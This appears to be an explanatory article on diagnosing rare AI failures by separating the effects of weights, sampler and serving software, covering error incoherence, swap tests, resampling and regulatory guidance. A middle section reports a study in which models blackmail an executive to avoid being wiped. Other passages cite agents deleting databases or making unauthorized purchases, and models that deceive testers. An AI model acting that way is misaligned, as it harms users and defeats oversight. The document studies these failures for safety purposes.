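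Having people read every flagged answer usually takes less work. In 100,000 runs with the same grader, they would read about 1,090 answers and find 90 real cases, but the grader would have missed another 10. Checking a random sample of the unflagged answers helps only a little. If a sample of 3,000 contains no real cases, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1 percent of the unflagged answers could still be real cases, which would double the estimated rate. The team can reduce the misses by telling the grader to flag anything doubtful, but people would then have more answers to read.

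## Tracing a failure to the weights, the sampler or the software

Once a team knows how often a failure occurs, it can look for the cause. An easy first step is to rerun the inputs that failed. If the failure happens every time, the deployed model is consistently wrong about those inputs. If it happens only in some runs, something varies between them.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this check into a measurement. Suppose a model fails a question in a fraction e of its runs, and each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The average squared error is then e, which splits into two parts:

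e = e² + e(1 − e).

The first part is the squared *bias*, the error of the model's average result. The second is the *variance*, the spread of single runs around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = Σ e(1 − e) / Σ e,

where the sums run over all the questions. In this pass-or-fail case it has a simple meaning. If someone picks a failed run at random and repeats the same question, error incoherence is the chance that the second run succeeds.

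The table compares three imagined models on ten questions.

| Which questions the model fails | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question always, the others never | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Every question in 10% of runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Every question in 50% of runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but asking again usually fixes the second model's errors and never the first's. The third model fails five times as often as the second but has lower error incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

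### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. They also tested the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For SWE-bench, the researchers applied the pass-or-fail calculation to every unit test. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on KL divergence, and other error measures gave similar trends.

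They then grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, groups with longer reasoning had higher error incoherence. On SWE-bench, error incoherence was also higher when models took more actions. Open-ended safety questions have no single right answer from which to measure bias, but their answers also generally varied more with longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every run.

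Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. Greater difficulty doesn't necessarily raise error incoherence, which falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the table above when every question is made harder by the same amount. But harder questions could still produce less consistent errors for reasons unrelated to length.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although their accuracy was similar to that of the shorter runs. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but the questions themselves might still contribute to it. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then disagree more often regardless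 of which model wrote them.

When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make answers vary more. An unusually long run may often be a sign that the model is uncertain.

### Mixed results on model size

The evidence on model size is weaker. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions as the models got larger, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

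In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (about 47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. Larger transformers finished closer to that point. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

They also cite a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, humans, other organisms and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The survey measured opinions about whether each one pursues a consistent set of goals, which is a much broader question than whether a model repeats its errors.

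### The dispute over "incoherence"

The original version of the paper and its blog post called the measure "incoherence." An essay titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this name is easily confused with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would have an error incoherence of almost 1, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. Neither score measures whether a model can pursue a goal over a long task.

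The essay also argues that in most of the experiments on size, errors became more consistent or stayed about as consistent as models grew. By its count, error incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions for Gemma 3. It disputes the meaning of the optimizer experiment because the smallest transformers had a large bias from lack of ability, not from pursuing a different goal. It adds that the paper largely ignores models that deceive their testers. Such a model could behave well throughout a test, so its bias there would reveal little about its goals.

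One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism, including that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also say the measure needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

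The researchers still defend the broader argument. They call the link with longer reasoning and action their most robust finding, and take it as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. One of them also argued that developers work to reduce total error, but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so improving capabilities doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors consistent.

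The narrow meaning is enough for tracing a failure, because the experiments on size and the argument about superintelligence don't affect whether a particular failure repeats.

### Why variation doesn't implicate the sampler

A failure that comes and goes may have a cause other than the sampler, since the variance in these experiments had other sources too. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten different sets with three runs for each. The optimizer experiment used greedy decoding, so its variance came from different starting points.

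Training can also teach a model to be inconsistent. Suppose half the training answers to a question are "yes" and half are "no." The training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of one half, so sampling at T = 1 reproduces the split. Pipis and colleagues deliberately created a similar policy in their graph experiment by using training examples split evenly among five paths. Reinforcement learning can preserve such a split if both answers receive the same reward.

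A consistent failure can also depend on the sampler. If a model has learned to give a wrong answer 51 percent of the time and the right one 49 percent, greedy decoding will give the wrong answer every time, and error incoherence will fall from 0.49 to 0. The failure will then look like a fixed belief, although the weights haven't changed.

Error incoherence is even less informative about rare behavior. If a stray word appears in 0.1 percent of the answers to every prompt, error incoherence is 0.999 whether a reward, a high temperature or a server bug caused it. Finding the cause requires changing one component at a time.

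### The swap test

A swap test runs two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with each of two samplers, using the same prompts and software for all four combinations. The early checkpoint was saved before the suspected part of training, and the final checkpoint is the deployed one. The rates below are invented.

| | Training sampler | Deployment sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.1% | 0.4% |
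| Final checkpoint | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The failure rate rises by 2.3 percentage points from the top left to the bottom right. How much of this the sampler seems to explain depends on which component changes first. Changing the sampler first adds 0.3 points, and changing the weights then adds 2.0. In the other order, the weights add 0.4 and the sampler adds 1.9. Averaging over the two orders gives

sampler: (0.3 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.1 points

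weights: (0.4 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.2 points.

This average is called a Shapley value. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same idea to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run.

The averages don't show an important interaction between the two changes. If their effects added up, the final checkpoint with the deployment sampler would fail in 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8 percent of runs. It actually fails in 2.4 percent, so the other 1.6 percentage points appear only when both changes are present. Averaging splits those points equally between the two components, which is a fair convention but doesn't establish what caused the failures.

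The effects look more independent when expressed as multiples. The deployment sampler multiplies the failure rate by 4 with the early checkpoint and by 4.8 with the final one. Multiplying the separate effects would give 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 2.0 percent, which is close to the actual rate. This may be because the sampler makes an unusual token more common, while training makes the model more likely to fail after that token.

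Because of the interaction, the averages don't predict how well a fix would work. Going back to either the training sampler or the early checkpoint would by itself remove most of the failures, 1.9 of the 2.4 points for the sampler and 2.0 for the checkpoint.

With 10,000 independent runs per cell, the standard error would be about 0.09 points for each average and 0.18 for the interaction. With only 1,000 runs per cell, the team would expect one failure in the top-left cell, and the 95 percent interval for the interaction would run from about 0.5 to 2.7 points.

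The serving software can be a third component. To check whether it matters, the team can run the final checkpoint with the deployment sampler in a simple reference program and compare the failure rate with the live service. If the rates match, the team can leave the software out of the test. If they differ, a full test of all three components has eight combinations and six orders to average over. The production runs need realistic traffic and the same hardware, since faults like those at Anthropic in 2025 may appear only at certain batch sizes.

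"Weights" covers everything that changed between the two checkpoints, including rewards, training data and errors caused by training-inference mismatch. Comparing checkpoints from the end of each training stage can show when the behavior became more common. Identifying which reward or data caused it requires other evidence, as the goblin case below shows.

### Finding where runs diverge

The swap test compares whole runs. To find where one run went wrong, the team can compare three probabilities for each token: the model's own at T = 1, the one after temperature and truncation, and the one the server reported.

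If the reference program gives a token zero probability after truncation but the server produced it anyway, the software is a likely cause. Rounding could also explain the difference if the token was at the edge of the allowed set, so the team should rule that out first. If the model gave the token a low probability and the temperature raised it greatly, the sampler probably contributed. If the token was already likely at T = 1, either the weights favor it in that context or an earlier token led to the mistake.

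A surprising token isn't necessarily important. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that where a model spreads its probability widely, the options are often near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's." To find out whether a token matters, the team tracing the failure has to generate new continuations from that point.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. They generated one answer and recorded the likely alternatives at each token. Then they substituted each alternative, generated a batch of continuations, and used another language model to extract the final answers. If f is the failure rate of the continuations, then at any point

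f(text so far) = Σ q(w) f(text so far, then w),

where q(w) is the chance that the sampler draws token w next. A large change in f after one token marks a fork.

On one question that required combining facts, most of GPT-3.5's continuations from points before the 34th token ended with the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney. Nearly all continuations from after that token ended with a different actress, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found such forks in many answers across seven tasks, sometimes at a space or a punctuation mark. The final answer was usually almost certain by the time the model wrote it, so its probability did not reveal the earlier fork.

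Outputs can fork without a random draw. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) used greedy decoding throughout and weakened a pattern inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favors common words. In one arithmetic problem, the unmodified model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the right answer. The sampler was the same both times, so the difference came from inside the model.

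### How many continuations to run

Redrawing one token and generating a single new continuation shows little about that token's effect, because the model also redraws everything after it and a later token might have changed the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* identifies this problem in agents. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains software agents by comparing alternative continuations, warns that one pair can't establish what an action caused. Comparing many continuations generated from just before the token with many from just after it addresses the problem, because later randomness affects both groups and averages out.

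For agents, the new runs must also start in the same environment, because the agent may have changed files, sent messages or moved to another web page. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the transcript isn't enough to attribute a failure to an earlier event. They recommend restoring a working copy of the agent and its environment from the middle of the run, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. They also recommend measuring how accurately the restored copy reproduces the original run. In one of their checks, all 24 cases matched the live run once the software had restored the position in the random number stream.

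Even with a good copy, runs soon stop being comparable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28 percent of pairs, and the words on their pages overlapped by about half. Later differences could reflect the different pages as much as the removed action.

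### A resampling study of blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a more serious failure. In the test scenario, a company assistant called Alex reads emails saying that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m., and others revealing that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences about the importance of their own survival. The researchers tested whether those sentences lead to the threat.

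The study used four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95. For each model, it collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with that sentence and the distribution when the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

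This first measure gave roughly similar results for every kind of sentence, partly because a model often returns to an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They call the number of attempts this took the sentence's *resilience*, and they recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never appeared.

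Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with two about equally likely possibilities, 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had more effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier resampling study, also found that sentences about planning or uncertainty mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

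The resampling results make a survival drive a less likely explanation for these models in this scenario, though someone who read only the transcript might have blamed one. Macar and colleagues don't treat the results as proof, because a model's internal computation can differ from what it writes. They also studied few scenarios, and the method takes a lot of compute, since a single run with 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations at 100 per sentence.

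Another of their tests shows that a failure may have no single starting point. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, and picked 40 runs in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and generated 100 continuations from each cutoff. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as how often the model wrote "Wait," a word that often introduces a correction. It appeared 30 percent less often in reasoning written with the hint.

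In tests on job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. The text that best predicts a failure may therefore be the last step before it rather than the cause.

### Letting another model continue

Another way to separate the effects of the weights from those of the sampler is to give the same unfinished text to a different model with the same decoding settings. When Pipis and colleagues did this with the looping student model described earlier, its teacher escaped the loop under greedy decoding. They also sampled continuations from both models at a high temperature, and the teacher's were far more likely to contain the ideas needed to solve the problem. Since the text and settings were the same, the difference comes from the student's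 weights.

This comparison works best if the second model could plausibly have written the text. Macar and colleagues found that sentences taken from other models, or written by people, usually had little effect on whether a model went on to blackmail. The model's own sentences with the same intended meaning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the sentences from outside the model had no visible effect on the next few words, compared with 11 percent of the model's own. If a second model recovers from a bad start, it may be ignoring text that doesn't fit its style. An earlier checkpoint of the same model is therefore usually a better comparison than an unrelated model.

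### A habit traced to a reward

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, introduced in the first section, shows how investigators can trace a behavior beyond "the weights" to a particular reward. Rerunning a single prompt would probably have made the goblins look like chance. Investigators could recognize the habit because the rate of mentions was rising.

OpenAI began looking at verbal tics in November 2025, after users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found an increase, but it didn't seem alarming until it grew with GPT-5.4. The investigators then found that the mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, and argued that a general trend in internet language would have spread them more evenly across personalities.

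That pointed to the personality, but its instructions included playful language as a requirement and could have caused the habit without any reward. The comparison of training outputs described in the first section kept the task constant, so it could show which reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins. Finally, OpenAI tracked the words through training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, which suggested that the habit was spreading beyond the situation where the reward applied.

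A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. An investigator who tested only GPT-5.5 would have found a habit in the weights and no current feature to explain it.

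The explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, training two otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward. In about a quarter of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward didn't score outputs with creature words higher. Reusing model outputs as training data also makes it hard to tell how much of the later increase came directly from the reward.

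### When training carries a rare draw through

Some failures occur only when the sampler picks an unlikely token and the model responds badly to it. The table shows one way the invented rates in the swap test could arise if every failure begins with the same unusual token.

| Checkpoint and sampler | Chance of the token | Chance of failure after it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, training | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
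| Early, deployment | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Final, training | 0.625% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Final, deployment | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |

Training made the token only slightly more common, but it raised the model's chance of failing after the token from 20 to 80 percent. The deployment sampler made the token four to five times as common. The swap test alone can't show the two failure rates, but resampling from just after the token would.

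The failure happens only when the sampler picks the token and the model doesn't recover from it, so even these numbers don't determine how much of the failure is due to the sampler. The swap test's division of the increase into 1.1 and 1.2 points is reasonable, but another way of averaging would give different shares, and no further runs could show which is right.

The tests also cannot show whether training rewarded the bad continuation. Suppose each training rollout had a 0.625 percent chance of containing the token. In a training run as large as R1-Zero's, about 33,000 of the 5.3 million answers would contain it, so training would have had many chances to reward or penalize what followed. If truncation excluded the token from the rollouts, training never rewarded or penalized what follows it, and the model's behavior after the token must have come from pretraining or from training on other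 situations. The final weights could behave identically in both cases.

If the developer kept the rollouts and their rewards, the team can separate these possibilities by searching the rollouts for the token and comparing the rewards of answers that recovered with those of answers that carried on. If the developer deleted these records, the team can still train new models from the early checkpoint with the suspected reward removed, but it would need to train several because training runs differ randomly.

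## Judging the harm and choosing what to change

A team that knows the cause of an odd behavior still has to judge how much harm it could do. One argument for treating unselected behavior as mostly harmless is that serious harm usually takes several steps that fit together. To steal data, for example, an agent has to find it, get access to it, copy it and send it somewhere. A trained goal can connect those steps because each one serves the goal, but noise can't, because a random draw at one step has no influence on the draw at the next. On this view, noise produces isolated slips that a model or user can usually correct.

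The argument is sound if the draws are independent. Suppose a harmful sequence needs four actions in a row, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being drawn. The chance of all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, so the expected number of events in ten million uses is 0.1.

Now suppose only the first action depends on a 1 percent chance of being sampled, and training has taught the model to follow it with the other three. Ten million uses would then produce 100,000 events. The noise is no greater than before, but the four actions now occur together because of what the model learned in training.

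Most real cases probably lie between these two. If each later step follows the one before it with probability c, the expected number of events is 10⁷ × 0.01 × c³.

| Chance of each later step (c) | Expected events in ten million uses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 12,500 |
| 100% | 100,000 |

Language models tend to continue in line with the text so far, including its mistakes, so a team shouldn't assume that c is small. The team can measure c by resampling from just after the first step.

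A shared cause can also make separate slips coincide. If a server fault affects 1 percent of runs and gives each of the four slips a 50 percent chance in those runs, each slip's average rate over all runs is 0.5 percent. Multiplying the four averages gives an expected 0.006 cases of all four slips coinciding in ten million runs, but the actual figure is 6,250, a million times higher.

### When one step is enough

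The argument also fails where a single step does serious damage that no one can undo, because the harm then requires only one lapse at the wrong moment, not a series of coordinated actions. To illustrate their comparison with industrial accidents, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, gives more ordinary examples, such as agents that delete production databases or make unauthorized purchases. In the researchers' tests on a customer service benchmark, the most common violations for every model were wrong charges and refunds, which a single wrong number can cause.

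They argue that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. For example, an agent that makes a $1 mistake in 1 percent of runs costs an average of one cent per run. Another agent that destroys $50,000 worth of data in one run out of 100,000 costs an average of 50 cents per run, even though it fails a thousand times less often.

### Quantilizers

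Randomness can also be a safeguard. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit any gap between the score and what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the example in *New paper* (2015) of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

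A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the trades that human professionals make. *When to use quantilization* defines it as ranking the actions by expected score and picking at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. It imitates the base distribution when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Within the top fraction, rescaling divides each action's probability by q. Outside it, the probability is zero, and an action on the boundary counts only in part. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

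Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the cost function is unknown. No rule with the same guarantee can get a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, the bound would fail whenever the whole cost fell on that action. Among rules that stay within this limit, the quantilizer puts as much probability as possible on the best-scoring actions.

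The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one human trade in a million caused a crash, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could raise that rate to as much as one in 10,000. "When to use quantilization" justifies starting from human behavior on the grounds that people may forget some failures when they write a reward, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The uniform distribution in epsilon-greedy exploration has no such justification. Beside the cliff in the earlier example, one move in four leads over the edge, so a quantilizer with q at 0.25 could step off every time if its score wrongly ranked that move highest.

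The bound also assumes that the harm depends on a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q at 0.1, the factors multiply, and the bound for the whole sequence is 10¹⁰ times the expected harm under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by choosing one policy for the whole sequence and treating the unknown harm as a penalty on the reward. Even with a safe base distribution whose top fraction scores well, quantilizing may not help if the only way to score well is to do harm.

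Similar arithmetic applies to some common language model methods. Picking the best of n sampled answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before. Top-p truncation at temperature 1 makes any token at most 1/p times as likely at a given step. Neither method protects against a model that was already likely to do harm. Raising the temperature changes the base distribution that these limits are measured against.

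### Failures that scatter and failures that copies share

Companies run many copies of the same model, so the total harm also depends on whether the copies fail together. For example, 1,000 copies might each do one job a day and fail 1 percent of the time on average. They could fail independently, or one day in 100 could bring an input that makes them all fail.

| | Scattered | Shared |
|---|---|---|
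| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days with at least one failure | Nearly all | 1 in 100 |
| Failures on the worst days | About 20 | 1,000 |

If each failure does the same damage, the two cases are equally harmful. If the damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a day, as it might when many trading programs sell the same share at once, the shared failures do about 90 times as much harm. But if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the scattered failures are far worse, because at least one is almost certain to happen on the first day.

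Scattered failures are easier to notice than shared ones. In this example, 300 runs on any inputs would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one scattered failure. Repeating an ordinary input would never reveal the shared failure, so testers need to try many different inputs. But once they find an input that triggers it, they can reproduce the failure at will, and one fix protects every copy.

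The Princeton researchers also argue that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, people can identify those tasks and deal with them, but they can't if it fails on different tasks each time. That is true for a customer who can only decide which tasks to give the agent. But an operator who controls the sampler may be able to reduce scattered failures on all tasks at once, while a shared error in the weights could require retraining.

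Chance can also decide which runs go wrong even when all copies have learned the same harmful continuation, as in the example with 100,000 events. Comparing copies on a single day might make these failures look like unrelated accidents, but reading the failed runs side by side would show that they all continue in the same way.

### Comparing the remedies

When a failure happens only if the sampler makes an unlikely draw and the model then continues with the error, the failure rate is the probability of the draw times the probability that the model continues with the error after it. Cutting either probability to a tenth prevents the same number of failures, so the team can start with whichever is easier to reduce.

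**Repairing the software** comes first if a reference program with the same weights and sampler doesn't show the failure. Changing the weights would leave the software fault in place. Anthropic's switch to an exact top-k search reduced efficiency only slightly. Thinking Machines' fix for batch effects slows generation much more and only makes answers repeatable.

**Truncation** adds almost no computation, but it may well keep an action that has a probability of only 1 percent. If the best action has a probability of 90 percent and ten others have 1 percent each, top-p at 0.95 keeps five of the ten and makes each slightly more likely. Stricter truncation would remove those five, but it would also remove good answers that are rare.

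An operator can avoid much of that loss by reducing randomness only for consequential steps, such as a payment or a deletion. In the three-token example from the first section, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 cuts a token's probability from 1 percent to about 0.012 percent, which would reduce the 100,000 events to about 1,200. The refusal gate that Howard and colleagues tested applies the same idea and adds little delay. However, the software has to detect a consequential step before the model takes it, and an earlier random draw may already have led the model toward a bad action. Greedy decoding also picks the wrong action every time if that action is even slightly more probable than the alternatives.

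**A majority vote** over several runs greatly reduces scattered errors. If each run fails independently 1 percent of the time, a majority of three fails about 0.03 percent of the time and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. The 100,000 events become about 3,000 or 100, with three or five times the computation. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining samples reduces variance, but they note that this may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible. A vote can't undo one run's deletion of a database, so the runs would have to propose actions without carrying them out. If they all start from the same flawed history, they may still all propose the same mistake. Voting also makes consistent errors more frequent. If each run fails 60 percent of the time, a majority of three fails about 65 percent of the time.

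**Training under the deployment sampler** makes the reward reflect the noise that users will encounter. In the cliff task, Sarsa allowed for noise by taking a longer path, which helped while the noise was on but was unnecessary once it was off. The evidence for language models is less clear. AceReason-Nemotron's developers chose a lower temperature for inference than the one that worked best in training, so an exact match isn't always best. Matching the samplers also doesn't cover draws too rare to appear in training. For those, the team could start some rollouts just after the rare draw and reward the model for recovering.

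**Retraining the weights** is the most direct remedy for a harmful continuation or a bad reward. It is also the slowest, since the new model needs a full set of tests and may have new problems. The team may need a stopgap until then, like OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins. A sampler change can also serve as a stopgap if the failure depends on a rare draw.

| Cause found | What to change first | What it won't fix |
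|---|---|---|
| Server or compiler fault | The software | Similar habits in the weights |
| Draws from the tail | Truncation | Unlikely tokens inside the allowed set |
| Temperature too high for some steps | The temperature at those steps | Actions the model already prefers |
| Independent errors in answers people can compare | A majority vote | Shared errors, or acts already done |
| Training that ignored noise the deployment needs | Training under the deployment sampler | Draws too rare to appear in rollouts |
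| A continuation or preference that training reinforced | The reward or data, then the weights | Harm before the new model is ready |

None of these remedies reduces the rate of irreversible errors to zero. For actions that can't be undone, the operator should also add safeguards outside the model, such as keeping backups, delaying deletions for a day or requiring a person to approve large payments. With a delay, a mistaken deletion causes a disaster only if somebody also misses the warning.

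### What official guidance requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring tests under deployed settings. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Signing is optional, because providers may show in other ways that they comply with the act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

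Companies that sign the code must "match the expected use context" when they test a model, for example by using equivalent tools and supporting software. They must also show that the results are a fair guide to behavior outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test conditions differ from real ones. The sections on these duties don't mention temperature or truncation. A reasonable reading of "use context" includes the sampler, especially since the code lists "model configurations" among the possible sources of risk, but a company could argue otherwise.

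The same part of the code requires testers to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Such people can choose any available setting, so testing only the default temperature would be hard to defend when customers can raise it. Testers may also need several attempts at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with this requirement and counts results over five attempts as one way of varying the computing power used in a test.

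Two other duties could apply after release. A company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a material change in the model's behavior or use undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. A new default temperature could be such a change. After a serious incident, the company must also analyze the root cause, including the factors that contributed to the harmful output. That would be difficult to do properly without a record of the sampler.

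NIST announced its draft of voluntary advice in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In their comment, the Princeton researchers say the draft asks for tests that reflect real use, but they object that it treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

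*Best Practice* (2026) gives the most specific advice on samplers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. Evaluators are told to "document and justify" their choices of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to reflect the conditions of use as far as is practical. The document also warns that outputs vary at temperature 0 and that a provider's bugs or quantization can degrade a model, so evaluators should compare early results with published scores. But it mainly covers capability tests, and explicitly excludes the tests that matter most for unselected behavior, those of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

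None of this guidance explicitly requires testing at the exact sampling settings users will have. A careful team would test the default settings and the riskiest combination customers can choose.

### Who answers for a setting that a customer changed

It is unclear who is legally responsible for a changed temperature. Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration*, a compliance vendor's guide to the AI Act, divides duties among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system on it and the organization that uses the system. It emphasizes that the model provider's compliance doesn't reduce the system builder's obligations. This division doesn't settle the question, and the answer may depend on the contract and on how the system is used.

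It makes sense to assign responsibility to whoever controls the setting. The provider should be responsible for the default and for the whole range it allows, because it can foresee that some customers will use the extremes. If it fixes the sampler, as Anthropic does for its recent models, the customer has no sampling choice to be responsible for. A customer who picks a value within the allowed range should test it in the application and take responsibility for that choice. An intermediary such as OpenRouter should tell customers when it ignores a setting they have sent.

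Operators control much more when a model is open, because they can change the sampler, the serving software and the weights. The developer can still publish the settings it tested and warn about those that weaken refusals or cause loops. Whoever runs the server should log the settings used for each request, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell later whose choice caused a failure.
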